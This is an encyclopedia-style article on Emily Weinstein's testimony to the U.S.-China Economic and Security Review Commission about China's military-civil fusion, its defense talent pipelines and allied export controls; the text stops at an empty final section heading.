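# Emily Weinstein's testimony to the U.S.-China Commission on defense talent, military-civil fusion and export controls

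## The witness, the Commission and the two hearings

Emily S. Weinstein is a specialist in China's science and technology policy who has testified twice before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress. On March 19, 2021, she described military-civil fusion, China's strategy of developing its economy and military together by moving technology, people and money between the two. On August 3, 2022, she discussed what the United States and its allies could learn from the export controls they had just placed on Russia. Both times she was working at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University. She made seven recommendations across the two statements. Both statements deal with Washington's difficulty in keeping American technology and capital away from the Chinese military when it is often hard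 to tell the military apart from the civilian economy.

### An advisory body that meets in Senate rooms

Congress created the Commission in October 2000 through that year's defense authorization act. The Commission's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) quotes its mandate as "to monitor, investigate, and report to Congress" on what trade and economic ties with China mean for U.S. national security. Party leaders in Congress choose the commissioners, and there were twelve in August 2022. The Senate Republican leader, John Thune, reappointed the current chair, Randall Schriver, according to the Commission's *Commission Members* page.

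The Commission can recommend laws but cannot advance a bill. It is easily mistaken for a Senate committee because it borrows Senate rooms. The Senate commerce committee secured the room for the 2021 hearing, and the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions secured the one for 2022.

Two commissioners chair each hearing. Witnesses submit a written statement and then speak for up to seven minutes each, and the commissioners question the panel after all of them have spoken. Some witnesses also answer further questions in writing, though neither hearing volume contains such answers from Weinstein. Most of the substance is in the written statement. Weinstein's 2021 statement ran to nineteen pages with 75 footnotes, far more than anyone could read aloud in seven minutes. Questions take up most of the session. On her 2021 panel, three witnesses at seven minutes each used about 21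 minutes of the hour and a half.

Each hearing belongs to a yearly cycle that ends in a report to Congress, which the law requires by December. At Weinstein's first appearance, Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler said the testimony would inform the Commission's internal debate over its advice to Congress (*Hearing on U.S. Investment in China's Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex*, 2021). In a section on the same subject in its annual report that November, the Commission (2021) described a Chinese military-industrial system made up of state and nonstate firms, research institutes and investment funds. The 2022 hearing was the last in its cycle, and Commissioner James Mann said in his opening remarks that it would also help shape the following year's research agenda.

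### Weinstein's career

Weinstein has a bachelor's degree in Asian studies from the University of Michigan and a master's in security studies from Georgetown. Before CSET, she researched Chinese domestic and foreign policy as an analyst at Pointe Bello, a strategic intelligence firm. The Commission's *Emily Weinstein* (2021), a short biography for the first hearing, also credits her with work on two Australian Strategic Policy Institute projects: a tracker of China's defense universities and a March 2020 report, "Uyghurs for sale". The Commission also pays for outside research, and in 2020 she co-wrote a report for it on China's space capabilities, separate from her testimony.

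In March 2021 Weinstein was a research analyst at CSET, working on innovation and domestic science policy in China. By August 2022 she was a research fellow and led the center's work on U.S. national competitiveness. Her testimony also shifted from how the Chinese system works to what American policy can do about it.

She then went into government as a senior policy advisor at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers U.S. export controls on dual-use goods and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military applications. She now works at the Commission, whose staff page, *Emily Weinstein*, listed her in May 2026 as director of the technology and innovation team. CSET's *Emily S. Weinstein* page still lists her at Commerce, but the Commission's page describes that post as a past one, so CSET's is almost certainly out of date. She gave both statements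 as an outside researcher, before she joined either Commerce or the Commission's staff.

### March 2021 and August 2022

The first hearing, "U.S. Investment in China's Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex", dealt mainly with finance. In its last weeks, the Trump administration had restricted U.S. investment in Chinese companies it labeled military-related, and the Biden administration appeared to be keeping the policy while delaying parts of it. Commissioner Bob Borochoff worried that American investors might unknowingly strengthen China's defense industry because the line between civilian and defense companies had become so blurred.

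Weinstein spoke on the third of four panels, which covered what China's markets for shares, bonds and private investment meant for U.S. national security. The Commission's agenda, *U.S. Investment in China's Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex* (2021), lists two other witnesses on her panel: Jason Arterburn, a program director at the research group C4ADS, and Nathan Picarsic, co-founder of the consultancy Horizon Advisory and a senior fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. Zachary Arnold, a CSET colleague, spoke on the first panel. CSET's press release that day quoted his warning that the United States could not assume investment restrictions would affect China's technological development. Weinstein described the system that U.S. money might reach, including its university-owned companies, industry alliances, state funds and talent programs.

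The second hearing, "Challenges from Chinese Policy in 2022: Zero-COVID, Ukraine, and Pacific Diplomacy", had a looser theme and covered three developments of the previous half year. Weinstein was on the second panel, "Russia's Invasion of Ukraine and Implications for Integrated Deterrence". Integrated deterrence is a Pentagon term for working with allies to discourage an attack, using economic and diplomatic tools as well as military ones. The Commission's agenda, *Challenges from Chinese Policy in 2022* (2022), lists the other witnesses as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, Edward Fishman of Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy and Sheena Chestnut Greitens of the University of Texas at Austin.

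House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had just visited Taiwan, and the commissioners had a possible war over the island in mind. In the Commission's transcript, *Hearing on Challenges from Chinese Policy in 2022* (2022), Mann observed that Beijing was watching the allied response to Russia as a sign of what it might face in a conflict over Taiwan. Schriver, the other co-chair, thought that the leaders who read the lessons of Ukraine accurately and adapted fastest might have an advantage if a conflict came. Weinstein's assignment was to address one part of those lessons, the multilateral export controls.

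These two appearances seem to be her only federal testimony. Her biography for the second hearing, the Commission's *Emily Weinstein*, gives March 2021 as the last time she had testified there. CSET's page lists testimony before two bodies, the Commission and a Wisconsin state senate committee. There is no sign that she has testified before a U.S. House or Senate committee. She could be confused with Emily Kilcrease, who sat on the Commission's export control panel of April 13, 2023, and whom Cordell Hull (2023) greeted as a fellow panelist in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*.

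The Wisconsin hearing, on security at universities, took place on October 19, 2021. According to the notice from the Wisconsin Senate Committee on Universities and Technical Colleges, *International Security in Institutions of Higher Education* (2021), Weinstein joined the list of speakers the day before, when Alex Joske, a researcher on the Chinese military's ties to foreign universities, came off it. A summary of her remarks is in the committee's draft report, filed together with Jeff Buhrandt's *Testimony on Foreign Influence in Higher Education Package* (2021), the University of Wisconsin System's response to the bills that came out of the hearing. She covered military-civil fusion, talent programs and the Chinese university system, much of which was also in her March statement. In WisPolitics' *Democratic Senators on the Committee on Universities and Technical Colleges unanimously object*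 (2022), the committee's Democrats complained that the chairman had written the report without them.

### What she meant by military-civil fusion

In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Weinstein (2021) defined military-civil fusion as "a holistic approach to national development" in which each new advance serves the economy and the military at the same time. She took its main objective from Christopher Ford, a former assistant secretary of state, who told the Commission in 2019 that China wanted materials, technology, knowledge, talent and money to flow freely between its military and commercial industries. The result would be a single system joining the People's Liberation Army (PLA), universities, state-owned defense firms, private companies, manufacturers and government agencies. Weinstein left open whether it would be finished, writing "when (and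 if) finalized", and estimates from within the Chinese government put the work at an early stage.

She also opposed calls for a single definition across the U.S. government. She thought the strategy was too broad for any definition to be both short and usable, and that a fixed one would hamper departments that deal with the strategy in different forms.

In this system, civilian technology moves into military use through spin-on (*mincanjun* in Chinese), and military technology moves into civilian use through spin-off (*junzhuanmin*). Both depend on dual-use technology, which has civilian and military applications.

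Her example of spin-on was the drone industry, where many of the important companies are private. Duan Xiaojun, chief executive of the drone maker Lingkong Technologies, told *China Economic Weekly* in 2019 that military firms had come to his company seeking to cooperate, and that the policy had increased military demand for drones. Another private firm, Ziyan, exhibited armed swarming drones the same year and claimed that they used artificial intelligence to guide themselves, find targets and carry out attacks. Both companies were promoting their businesses, so these examples are not strong evidence of what the PLA bought, but they do show that private firms wanted the military as a customer.

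Qualifying for defense contracts was slow. Some Chinese experts complained that a company had to maintain secrecy qualifications for three years before it could apply for licenses, which shut out most new firms. Until October 2017, a civilian company could need as many as four licenses; the authorities then merged two of them and cut about six months from the process. A state-owned think tank, citing PLA data, reported in 2019 that the number of qualified private firms had risen from just over 500 in 2013 to more than 2,300. Chinese state media put the figure at about 3,000. The counts differ, so the increase is clearer than the exact number. Weinstein thought the second figure understated private participation, because only a small subset of private firms need the licenses.

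Her example of spin-off was a vehicle for safety inspection and rescue after chemical accidents. Its maker, Shanghai Lingyao Ship Engineering, is a subsidiary of a research institute within China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation, a large state-owned defense group. The vehicle appeared in a December 2018 government catalog advertising 150 cases of military technology turned to civilian use. A catalog of successes is weak evidence of how often such transfers work, and the broader figures she cited were poor. China's defense patent office released 2,346 declassified patents in 2017, but the Chinese scholar Jiang Luming called many defense patents "sleeping beauties" because nobody had developed their commercial potential. A Chinese research center estimated in 2019 that 15 percent of defense-derived technologies reached commercial use in China, compared with 50 to 60 percent in developed countries.

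Weinstein responded to the figures showing slow progress by saying that, for a project of this size, signs of progress are more useful to watch than completion. That is sensible advice for an analyst following a strategy over decades, but it also makes the thesis easy to support, since almost any movement in the right direction counts in its favor.

### What changed under Xi Jinping

Weinstein wrote in her second paragraph that Chinese leaders have tried to put the commercial sector to work for the PLA since the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. She saw the policy's higher status and wider scope as new after Xi took power in 2012. Xi made it a national-level strategy in 2014–15 and developed tools meant to close the gap between civilian and defense organizations. The strategy also covered much more than weapons procurement, and she expected a successful version to involve innovation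 policy, education and even poverty alleviation. She relied on two analysts, Peter Wood and Alex Stone, for the stronger claim that Xi's strategy supersedes those of earlier leaders. CSET's press release attributed this view to "many experts", which is more than the written statement supports.

How far fusion has actually gone matters a great deal for policy, as the Wisconsin hearing showed. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman from the state, testified there too and gave a much harsher account. He said that under military-civil fusion "there is no purely civilian tech industry in China", because the Communist Party can take over any firm or innovation whenever it likes. If that is right, there is little point in sorting Chinese partners into safe and unsafe ones, so Gallagher wanted public universities to end all joint research with Chinese institutions.

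Weinstein agreed that the strategy had made civilian and military actors nearly impossible for outsiders to tell apart. But according to the committee's draft report, she also distinguished universities with open military ties from those with weaker ones, and advised American institutions to weigh a theater department differently from an engineering department. Her March statement also left room for collaboration where it served U.S. interests. Gallagher was describing what the party has the power to do, while Weinstein was mostly describing what it had done so far, which was still far less in 2021, judging by her evidence of licensing delays and unused patents. Her approach therefore depends on knowing which Chinese institutions have close defense ties and how those ties work.

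## Defense talent and the other channels of military-civil fusion

Weinstein's best evidence about which Chinese universities have close defense ties was a count of where their graduates found work. She and her colleague Ryan Fedasiuk published it in December 2020, three months before the hearing, in CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce*. They found that China's state-owned defense companies directly hired 6,000 graduates of 29 leading universities in 2019. Three quarters of them came from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities that answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and have long worked with the defense industry.

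### The graduate hiring data

Fedasiuk and Weinstein were responding to concern in Washington that Chinese students might earn graduate degrees in the United States and then go home to work on weapons. They examined 2019 employment data from 45 elite institutions to find out which universities posed the most risk. The defense companies recruited far more people with advanced degrees than with bachelor's degrees.

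The results support Weinstein's view that American institutions can tell riskier partners from safer ones. The Seven Sons supplied about 4,500 of the recruits, compared with about 1,500 from the other universities combined. But CSET also found that the vast majority of China's civilian universities appeared to have some connection to the defense industry. A rule against any partner with defense ties would exclude nearly all of them, so a workable rule has to consider how strong the ties are.

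The hiring figure covers one year of direct recruitment by state companies from elite universities. It leaves out graduates who joined private suppliers or the PLA, and anyone who moved into defense work later. Because it is a headcount, an American admissions office cannot use it to judge how likely a particular applicant is to end up in a weapons laboratory.

In her written statement, Weinstein presented the hiring as an example of spin-on. That description fits most of the hiring poorly, because a graduate who goes from one of the Seven Sons to a state missile company is following an old route within the defense sector. The 1,500 recruits from other universities are better evidence that civilian talent was moving into defense.

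In 2018 and 2019, 13 American companies also set up training programs at the Seven Sons, mostly to train faculty and develop courses in machine learning, big data and chip design. Chinese education ministry documents show that the partners included Chinese subsidiaries or joint ventures of Google, Intel, Microsoft and IBM.

### A scholarship with a defense job attached

Weinstein's clearest example of the state directing students into defense work was the National Defense Science and Technology Scholarship, which began in 2005. The ministry that runs the Seven Sons also runs the scholarship, which makes 2,000 awards a year: 1,200 to undergraduates, 700 to master's students and 100 to doctoral students. Each student receives 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) per academic year and must then work in China's defense science and technology industry for at least five years.

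Universities receive "demand plans" that list openings at defense employers. Plans for Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, listed 152 openings in 2020. They included a mechanical engineering job at a Shenyang aircraft maker, a computer science job at a shipbuilding research institute and engineering jobs at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's main nuclear weapons laboratory. Plans for Lanzhou University listed 14 openings in 2019, mostly in the nuclear industry. The plans let the state match students to specific shortages before they graduate. Weinstein took both counts from her own dataset, which makes them hard for others to check.

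The scholarship program is small. It gives 2,000 awards of 10,000 yuan each, which costs 20 million yuan a year, or roughly $3 million. Even if every award produced a new recruit, at least two-thirds of the 6,000 graduates counted in the 2019 data must have taken defense jobs without it.

Weinstein expected the Chinese program to remind the commissioners of two American ones, the Boren and Pickering fellowships, but argued that its political conditions were different. Applicants must love the motherland and support the leadership of the Communist Party, and students who make "anti-Party or anti-socialist remarks" breach their contract. She wrote that similar U.S. programs had "no such allegiance requirements".

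This is right about the party but too broad about allegiance. Both American fellowships are for U.S. citizens and lead to government jobs, and federal employees swear an oath to support and defend the Constitution. The five-year work requirement isn't unusual either. Pickering fellows owe the Foreign Service five years, while Boren fellows, who study languages abroad, owe at least one year of federal national security work. Unlike the American fellowships, the Chinese scholarship requires loyalty to a ruling party and penalizes students for what they say. A closer American counterpart is the Defense Department's SMART scholarship, which pays for science and engineering degrees in return for civilian work at the department.

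Weinstein also covered vocational colleges, which train technicians. Her example was Xingtai Polytechnic College in Hebei province, which the education ministry praised for its work in military equipment repair and special vehicle modification. She thought this largely civilian college showed the growing overlap between civilian and defense institutions. But the college belonged to the PLA's logistics department from 1979 to 1991, so some of its military work may be left over from that time.

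### Recruitment from abroad

These schemes train people inside China and are separate from efforts to recruit scientists from other countries. Weinstein's written statement does not discuss the best-known of those efforts, the Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008. According to the hearing transcript, she mentioned it once, in answer to a question, as an example of a term that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. She said U.S. agencies should save Chinese sources before Beijing takes them down.

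Her work on overseas recruitment is in other CSET publications. *Overseas Professionals and Technology Transfer to China*, which she and Fedasiuk published in July 2020, examines how professional associations of Chinese scientists and engineers abroad help move technology to China. In her testimony, she used only one finding from this research, that Chinese organizations are more likely to omit or obscure information in English than in Chinese. She also drew on CSET's Chinese Talent Program Tracker, an online catalog of state talent schemes, for her account of the defense scholarship.

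The U.S. CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars staff of federal research agencies from foreign talent recruitment programs. Researchers who seek federal grants must certify that they do not belong to a "malign" program, a category aimed mainly at China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Proclamation 10043, which President Trump issued in May 2020, denies entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion, most obviously graduates of the Seven Sons.

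Some in Congress want to go further. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party complained in *From Ph.D. to PLA* (2025) that U.S. universities each year admit thousands of Chinese nationals with academic ties to the military and defense industry. It called for stronger visa screening laws and praised the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign for ending dozens of agreements with Chinese universities.

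China has kept recruiting. Reuters reported in 2023 that a program called Qiming had replaced the Thousand Talents Plan. In October 2025, China introduced a visa for young foreign science and technology graduates that requires no job offer.

The main argument against tighter American rules is that they drive away scientists who have done nothing wrong. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 U.S.-based scientists of Chinese descent for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Most answered in the last months of the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ended in 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42 percent were afraid to conduct research. The survey measured fear, which may not lead people to leave, and prosecutions are more frightening than visa screening. Still, the results are a reason for concern because the United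 States depends on foreign-born scientists.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, also warned that blanket restrictions on research with Chinese universities could damage U.S. scientific leadership. Yet their data show how hard it is to choose which universities to restrict. They identified 51 universities that had won at least two AI-related contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024 and checked them against the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker of defense universities, which rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and did not list the other eight. East China Normal University, rated low risk, had won five contracts. The institute counts at least 68 universities that are officially part of China's defense system or under its defense industry agency, but some of the PLA's suppliers clearly have no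 such official status.

### Holding companies, alliances and a state fund

Weinstein described three other channels, which carry money and technology between universities, companies and the military. The first is the holding companies that many top Chinese universities use to own businesses, some of them in defense research and production. American universities invest too, but Weinstein warned against equating the two, because Chinese universities are much more beholden to their government.

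Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, had ten wholly owned subsidiaries. In August 2020 the Commerce Department added one of them, Xi'an Overland, to its Entity List of foreign parties that need a license to receive controlled U.S. goods, which is rarely granted. The department had concluded that Xi'an Overland was acquiring or trying to acquire American items for another listed party and in support of PLA programs. This is some of the strongest evidence in Weinstein's statement, because it concerns what a company did. Her other example from the university is weaker, because it concerns a stake that ended ten years before she testified. A subsidiary of the state aircraft group AVIC had owned 45 percent of one of the university's companies but gave up the stake in 2011.

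Tsinghua University, a civilian institution, was linked to the defense industry through Tsinghua Holdings and its subsidiary Tongfang. Tongfang set up a company to develop the university's research on microscopic sensors and machines, partly for the marine defense industry. Another Tongfang business made command-and-control and satellite navigation equipment. It paid no value-added tax on designated military products, which gave it a financial reason to sell to the military. Weinstein acknowledged that measuring how well such arrangements worked was hard.

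Industry alliances bring companies, universities and government bodies together around a technology or a region, usually with a ministry or military body in charge. The Sichuan alliance, which began in 2016 under a state-owned electronics group, was meant to share research resources and spread dual-use technology. The alliance and a center at the University of Electronic Science and Technology share an office for moving research into use. The electronics group is based in Mianyang, as is the nuclear weapons laboratory that recruits through the defense scholarship. Weinstein's evidence for the alliance is mostly official announcements of its aims, so it is unclear what technology has actually been transferred.

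The third channel is the national military-civil fusion investment fund, which the finance ministry and the defense industry agency launched in 2018. They planned to raise 150 billion yuan (about $23 billion), with 56 billion in the first phase. Both sums are much larger than any in the talent schemes. But Weinstein did not show what the fund had bought, and its shareholders included most of the big state defense groups. The fund's size doesn't show whether it brings new companies into defense or gives the old ones more capital.

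### How far fusion has come

Weinstein's two main measures of progress are compatible. The sharp rise in qualified private suppliers concerns spin-on, while the finding that only 15 percent of defense-derived technologies reach commercial use concerns spin-off. Neither is a very good measure. A license allows a company to compete for military work but does not show that it won any. The 15 percent estimate came from a Chinese paper proposing reforms, whose authors had a reason to stress the gap, and countries may count such transfers differently.

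At the hearing, Commissioner Roy Kamphausen asked whether military-civil fusion was different from China's earlier efforts to use civilian industry for military ends. Jason Arterburn pointed to the number of Chinese companies now expanding abroad. Nathan Picarsic thought the policy had largely evolved from earlier ones and that the security environment had changed more. Weinstein said spin-off, the movement of military technology into civilian markets, stood out to her. If that technology was now good enough to compete there, she argued, it should be a warning about the PLA's progress.

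This was one of her weaker answers. McFaul and colleagues recount that Deng Xiaoping was already encouraging defense companies to make civilian goods in 1978, so spin-off is an old policy. She also described spin-off as at an early stage in her written statement, and the 15 percent estimate is hardly evidence that military technology was competing well in civilian markets.

Two months earlier, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai had argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that American officials were misreading the policy, too often treating an ambition as an accomplished fact and assuming that Chinese companies in general were working for the military. Weinstein cited their paper and agreed that military-civil fusion was far from complete, but she thought it posed a significant challenge even at partial capacity. Most of her evidence concerned plans, licenses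 and institutions, so it supports their description of the present better than her concern about the future.

McFaul and colleagues later provided better evidence. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and studied the 338 organizations that had won at least two. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions did. One of these companies, the Xi'an drone maker Lyncon, won three contracts. It appears to be the company Weinstein called Lingkong, whose chief executive she had quoted on rising military demand.

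The large state companies still got most of the money. Among contracts with a published value, they won $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for companies without declared state ownership, and their average contract was more than four times as large. The Seven Sons won 114 contracts, so the universities that supplied most of the graduates in the 2019 data were also selling research to the PLA. The notices exclude classified purchases and cover a tiny part of Chinese military spending, and some apparently private companies may have hidden state ties. McFaul and colleagues could not say whether military-civil fusion had caused the wider mix of suppliers, which might also reflect the growth of China's technology industry. But the contracts show that private companies had become regular suppliers in at least this field, which Weinstein's licensing figures could not show.

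Other recent assessments are also mixed. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, concluded that the policy had sped up military modernization but that bureaucratic delays and poor organization still hampered research. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, attributed the limits on reform to a political system that rewards patronage over professional competence. Cheung (2025), in *Back to the Future*, described National Strategic Integration, a policy to join the civilian and military systems across many fields, as opaque and "still in its infancy". Estimates from within the Chinese government had put military-civil fusion at a similar stage when Weinstein testified.

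The policy has also become harder to follow in public documents. Weinstein had suggested that Washington use China's five-year plans to decide which industries to protect first. Vice Chairman Robin Cleveland objected that this would leave the United States always catching up, and Weinstein agreed that it should also start from its own strengths. Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler added that the Pentagon would base its decisions on which companies were advancing Chinese military modernization, which Beijing was unlikely to disclose. Since then, Beijing has largely stopped using the term "military-civil fusion" because it had become an irritant in relations with Washington, according to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), but it still pursues the strategy. The PLA, however, still publishes detailed requests for space, cyber and psychological warfare technology. CSET's *China's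 Military AI Wish List* (2026) suggests that it does so to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional defense industry.

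## Export controls with allies: the 2022 testimony

Export controls aimed at a military that buys from ordinary commercial companies have to cover commercial goods too, because such a military can get much of what it needs without importing weapons. In her August 2022 testimony, Weinstein argued that export controls work best when allies apply them together and for a clear purpose, but warned that the measures allies had used against Russia would have very different results in China.

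### The rules and the four controls on Russia

U.S. dual-use controls start from a list of sensitive goods, software and technology that may need an export license. Most consumer products are not on the list, and companies can usually export them freely. The government can extend controls beyond the list in three main ways. First, it can put a foreign company on the Entity List if specific facts suggest that the company poses a significant risk to U.S. security or foreign policy. Second, it can use end-user controls, which depend on who will receive an item. These can bar sales of a chip to an army or its suppliers while leaving it available to other buyers. Third, it can use the foreign direct product rule to control certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or equipment. The Commerce Department applied this rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company,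 in 2020.

The controls on Russia and Belarus used all of these tools. Weinstein's written statement divided the controls into four parts, following an overview by Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Economy-wide restrictions blocked even fairly basic technology if it had military uses or would help Russia's energy sector, but did not cover purely commercial goods. A new foreign direct product rule applied the same restrictions to foreign goods made with American technology. The Commerce Department also added more than 100 Russian and Belarusian organizations, which could receive only food and medicine, to the Entity List. New military end-user rules covered every U.S.-origin item, including consumer goods that normally need no license.

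### How well the Russian evidence has held up

Weinstein wrote that these controls, together with financial sanctions, appeared to have had a "rapid and harsh effect" on Russia's economy and military. She cited a forecast in an April 2022 Russian economy ministry document that GDP could fall by 12.4 percent that year, but Russia's statistics agency first put the actual fall at 2.1 percent and later revised that figure down. GDP was a poor measure of the export controls in any case, because high energy prices supported Russia's income while the controls targeted its access to technology.

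She also reported that U.S. exports to Russia in the newly controlled categories had fallen by 95.9 percent from a year earlier. This shows that American companies obeyed the rules, but not whether Russia found other suppliers. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, provided better evidence on that question when he found that countries that had imposed no sanctions were also exporting less to Russia.

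The largest of those countries was China. Based on public information, Weinstein thought Beijing appeared to be "acting carefully to abide by U.S. export controls", with the exception of a few companies. In June 2022 the Commerce Department had put five Chinese companies on the Entity List for continuing to supply listed Russian ones. Her judgment was reasonable at the time but became outdated. In April 2024 U.S. officials said China was providing about 90 percent of Russia's microelectronics imports and roughly 70 percent of its machine tool imports. That July, NATO's leaders accused China of sustaining Russia's defense industry with dual-use goods.

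Weinstein anticipated part of this problem. Commissioner Carolyn Bartholomew asked what Washington should do if Chinese equipment turned up on the battlefield. According to the Commission's transcript, Weinstein would have accepted controls on Norinco, a state arms maker, if it had supplied Russia directly. But she had found a powerful Nvidia graphics card on Chinese shopping sites that she could have bought herself, and she thought controls on such widely sold parts "would probably do more harm than good". If she was right, even a large coalition can't keep ordinary chips from a determined buyer, which makes the controls on Russia a weaker model of success.

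Weinstein also warned in her statement that China was preparing legal tools for retaliation, but she misdated one of them, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. China passed it in June 2021, not January. In January, the commerce ministry issued separate rules against foreign laws that reach into China.

### Why China would be harder

Weinstein doubted that allies would act together against China on this scale unless it invaded Taiwan. Even then, she argued, they would face a country far more self-sufficient than Russia, one that could take some technologies from research to production at home. China's leaders had made domestic innovation a goal in a 2006 science plan, long before most of the U.S. controls, and had set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. After the restrictions on Huawei, Beijing began telling companies to phase out American chips, though not Japanese, South Korean, European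 or Taiwanese ones. China was due to build 31 major chip factories by 2024, many of them for simpler chips that the U.S. controls mostly did not restrict.

But her statement also included evidence that China depends on foreign technology. Her CSET colleague Ben Murphy had studied 35 articles in which Chinese state media described the country's technological chokepoints, meaning technologies or inputs with so few suppliers that losing access to them would halt production. One was photolithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips. The head of a Chinese toolmaker said his company could not copy the machines of ASML, the Dutch market leader, even if it had the blueprints. China was more self-sufficient than Russia overall but still very vulnerable to losing access to some of the most important technologies. Commissioner Derek Scissors said China's need for imported commodities was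 another weakness, and Weinstein agreed.

The chokepoints support her case for working with allies, since many of the leading suppliers were in Europe, Japan and South Korea. She argued that if the United States acted alone, China could buy from those suppliers instead. A broader foreign direct product rule might stop this briefly, but it would eventually give companies a reason to move production out of reach of U.S. law.

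She also thought that controls could impose only "strategic delay" on China's technology industry, not cripple it. Her example at the hearing was SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which had just produced chips at 7 nanometers, a fairly advanced standard. She had found no evidence that American technology or equipment had helped, and concluded that SMIC must have relied on third parties or its own abilities. A lack of public evidence does not rule out American tools, but her wider point doesn't depend on that conclusion. Edward Fishman, who sat on the same panel, also thought the realistic aim was to keep China one or more generations behind. A delay is more useful if the leader keeps advancing, so Weinstein wanted to combine controls with "run faster" policies to support innovation at home and among allies.

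### The satellite case

Her main historical evidence against acting alone came from commercial satellites. In the 1990s, American companies allegedly helped a Chinese rocket maker find out why its launches had failed. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites out of the dual-use system and under the stricter arms-export rules known as ITAR, starting in 1999. Weinstein said the U.S. share of world satellite exports then fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. European companies began selling "ITAR-free" satellites, which had no American parts and which China could buy, and China became a leading space power anyway. She wrote that Washington had "inadvertently destroyed" the industry's competitiveness.

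The American share fell, but the size of the drop depends on the measure. Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) reported a drop in satellite manufacturing from an average of 83 percent before 1999 to 50 percent, and named industry overcapacity as another cause. Issue Number One, a City University of New York journalism site, attributed figures very close to Weinstein's, 75 and 25 percent, to the Aerospace Industries Association. The association's members said the rules were costing them billions of dollars a year.

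*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner 2020) raised more serious problems. Before the 1999 change, satellites had been under ITAR since 1976, except from 1996 to 1998, so Weinstein's starting point of 73 percent dates from a year when the strict rules already applied. Manufacturers also record revenue in the year of launch, often several years after the sale. The first ITAR-free satellite was launched in April 2005, so such satellites can explain very little of a decline that ends in that year. Meanwhile, the dot-com collapse had bankrupted some American satellite companies, and Europe was building up its own space industry for reasons other than ITAR. By 2013 the U.S. share of satellite manufacturing had recovered to 69 percent, with ITAR still in force.

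The controls still did some damage. The Space Review noted that after 1999 Chinese operators chose no satellites subject to U.S. export rules and instead ordered more than six from European and Israeli suppliers. The Commerce Department estimated that export controls cost the American industry $988 million to $2 billion in foreign sales from 2009 to 2012. These findings support Weinstein's claim that buyers go elsewhere, but not her claim that the rules destroyed the industry's competitiveness.

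Her research was more favorable to controls than her testimony. A month earlier, she and Tim Hwang had published a CSET study of the same case, *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*. It found that cutting a rival off was a "viable strategy" for slowing it down, though the effect faded as the technology spread, and that controls worked better when production was concentrated in a few places. That makes the most advanced chipmaking tools a good target, because a handful of companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of them. But it also means that Washington needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

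### "COCOM's daughter"

Weinstein proposed a new multilateral export control regime, a voluntary arrangement in which countries agree on which sensitive exports each will control under its own law. She had developed the idea with Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer who ran export controls at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017. *COCOM's daughter?* (Wolf and Weinstein, 2022) named the proposed regime after the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which Western countries created in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc.

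Four export control regimes already existed. Three deal with nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, succeeded COCOM and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. All four decide by consensus. Russia, which chaired the missile regime in 2022, belonged to every one except the chemical and biological group. It could block new controls in those three, and the other members could not expel it without its consent.

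The regimes' narrow purpose was a bigger obstacle to controls on China. Under its founding document, Wassenaar will not be directed against any state. Most allies had based their laws on the regimes' lists, so they had little power to stop an unlisted commercial product from going to a particular Chinese buyer. Military-civil fusion made this gap more serious because a civilian customer might also be a military supplier. The controls on Russia showed that allies could change their laws when they wanted to.

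Weinstein proposed four aims for the new regime: to respond to the security threat from China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, to make allied supply chains more resilient, to stop the use of commercial technology for human rights abuses, and to counter military-civil fusion. Wolf and Weinstein conceded that trying to do everything at once would probably fail, and they left open how to tell a security measure from trade protectionism. They wanted to start with a joint document recording what the allies had already agreed on Russia, and then to align rules on military buyers in countries under arms embargoes. In return, members would face fewer barriers to trade with one another, and most U.S. extraterritorial controls would not apply to their exports.

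The article left open which countries should join. In her testimony, Weinstein pointed to the 38 countries, including Taiwan, that had formed a de facto group after the invasion of Ukraine. She said it was imperative to include Taiwan for practical and moral reasons. The practical reason was TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which she said made more than half of the world's semiconductors. TSMC actually had a little over half of the contract chipmaking market, which is smaller, but the company was still indispensable for advanced chips.

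Weinstein thought the United States could begin without a new statute, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 calls for multilateral controls and lets the administration take any other action necessary to carry out the act's aims. She still urged Congress to "move swiftly to codify" the arrangement but didn't explain what it should pass. The allies' laws needed changing most, and she called getting the allies on board the harder part.

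### The commissioners' objections

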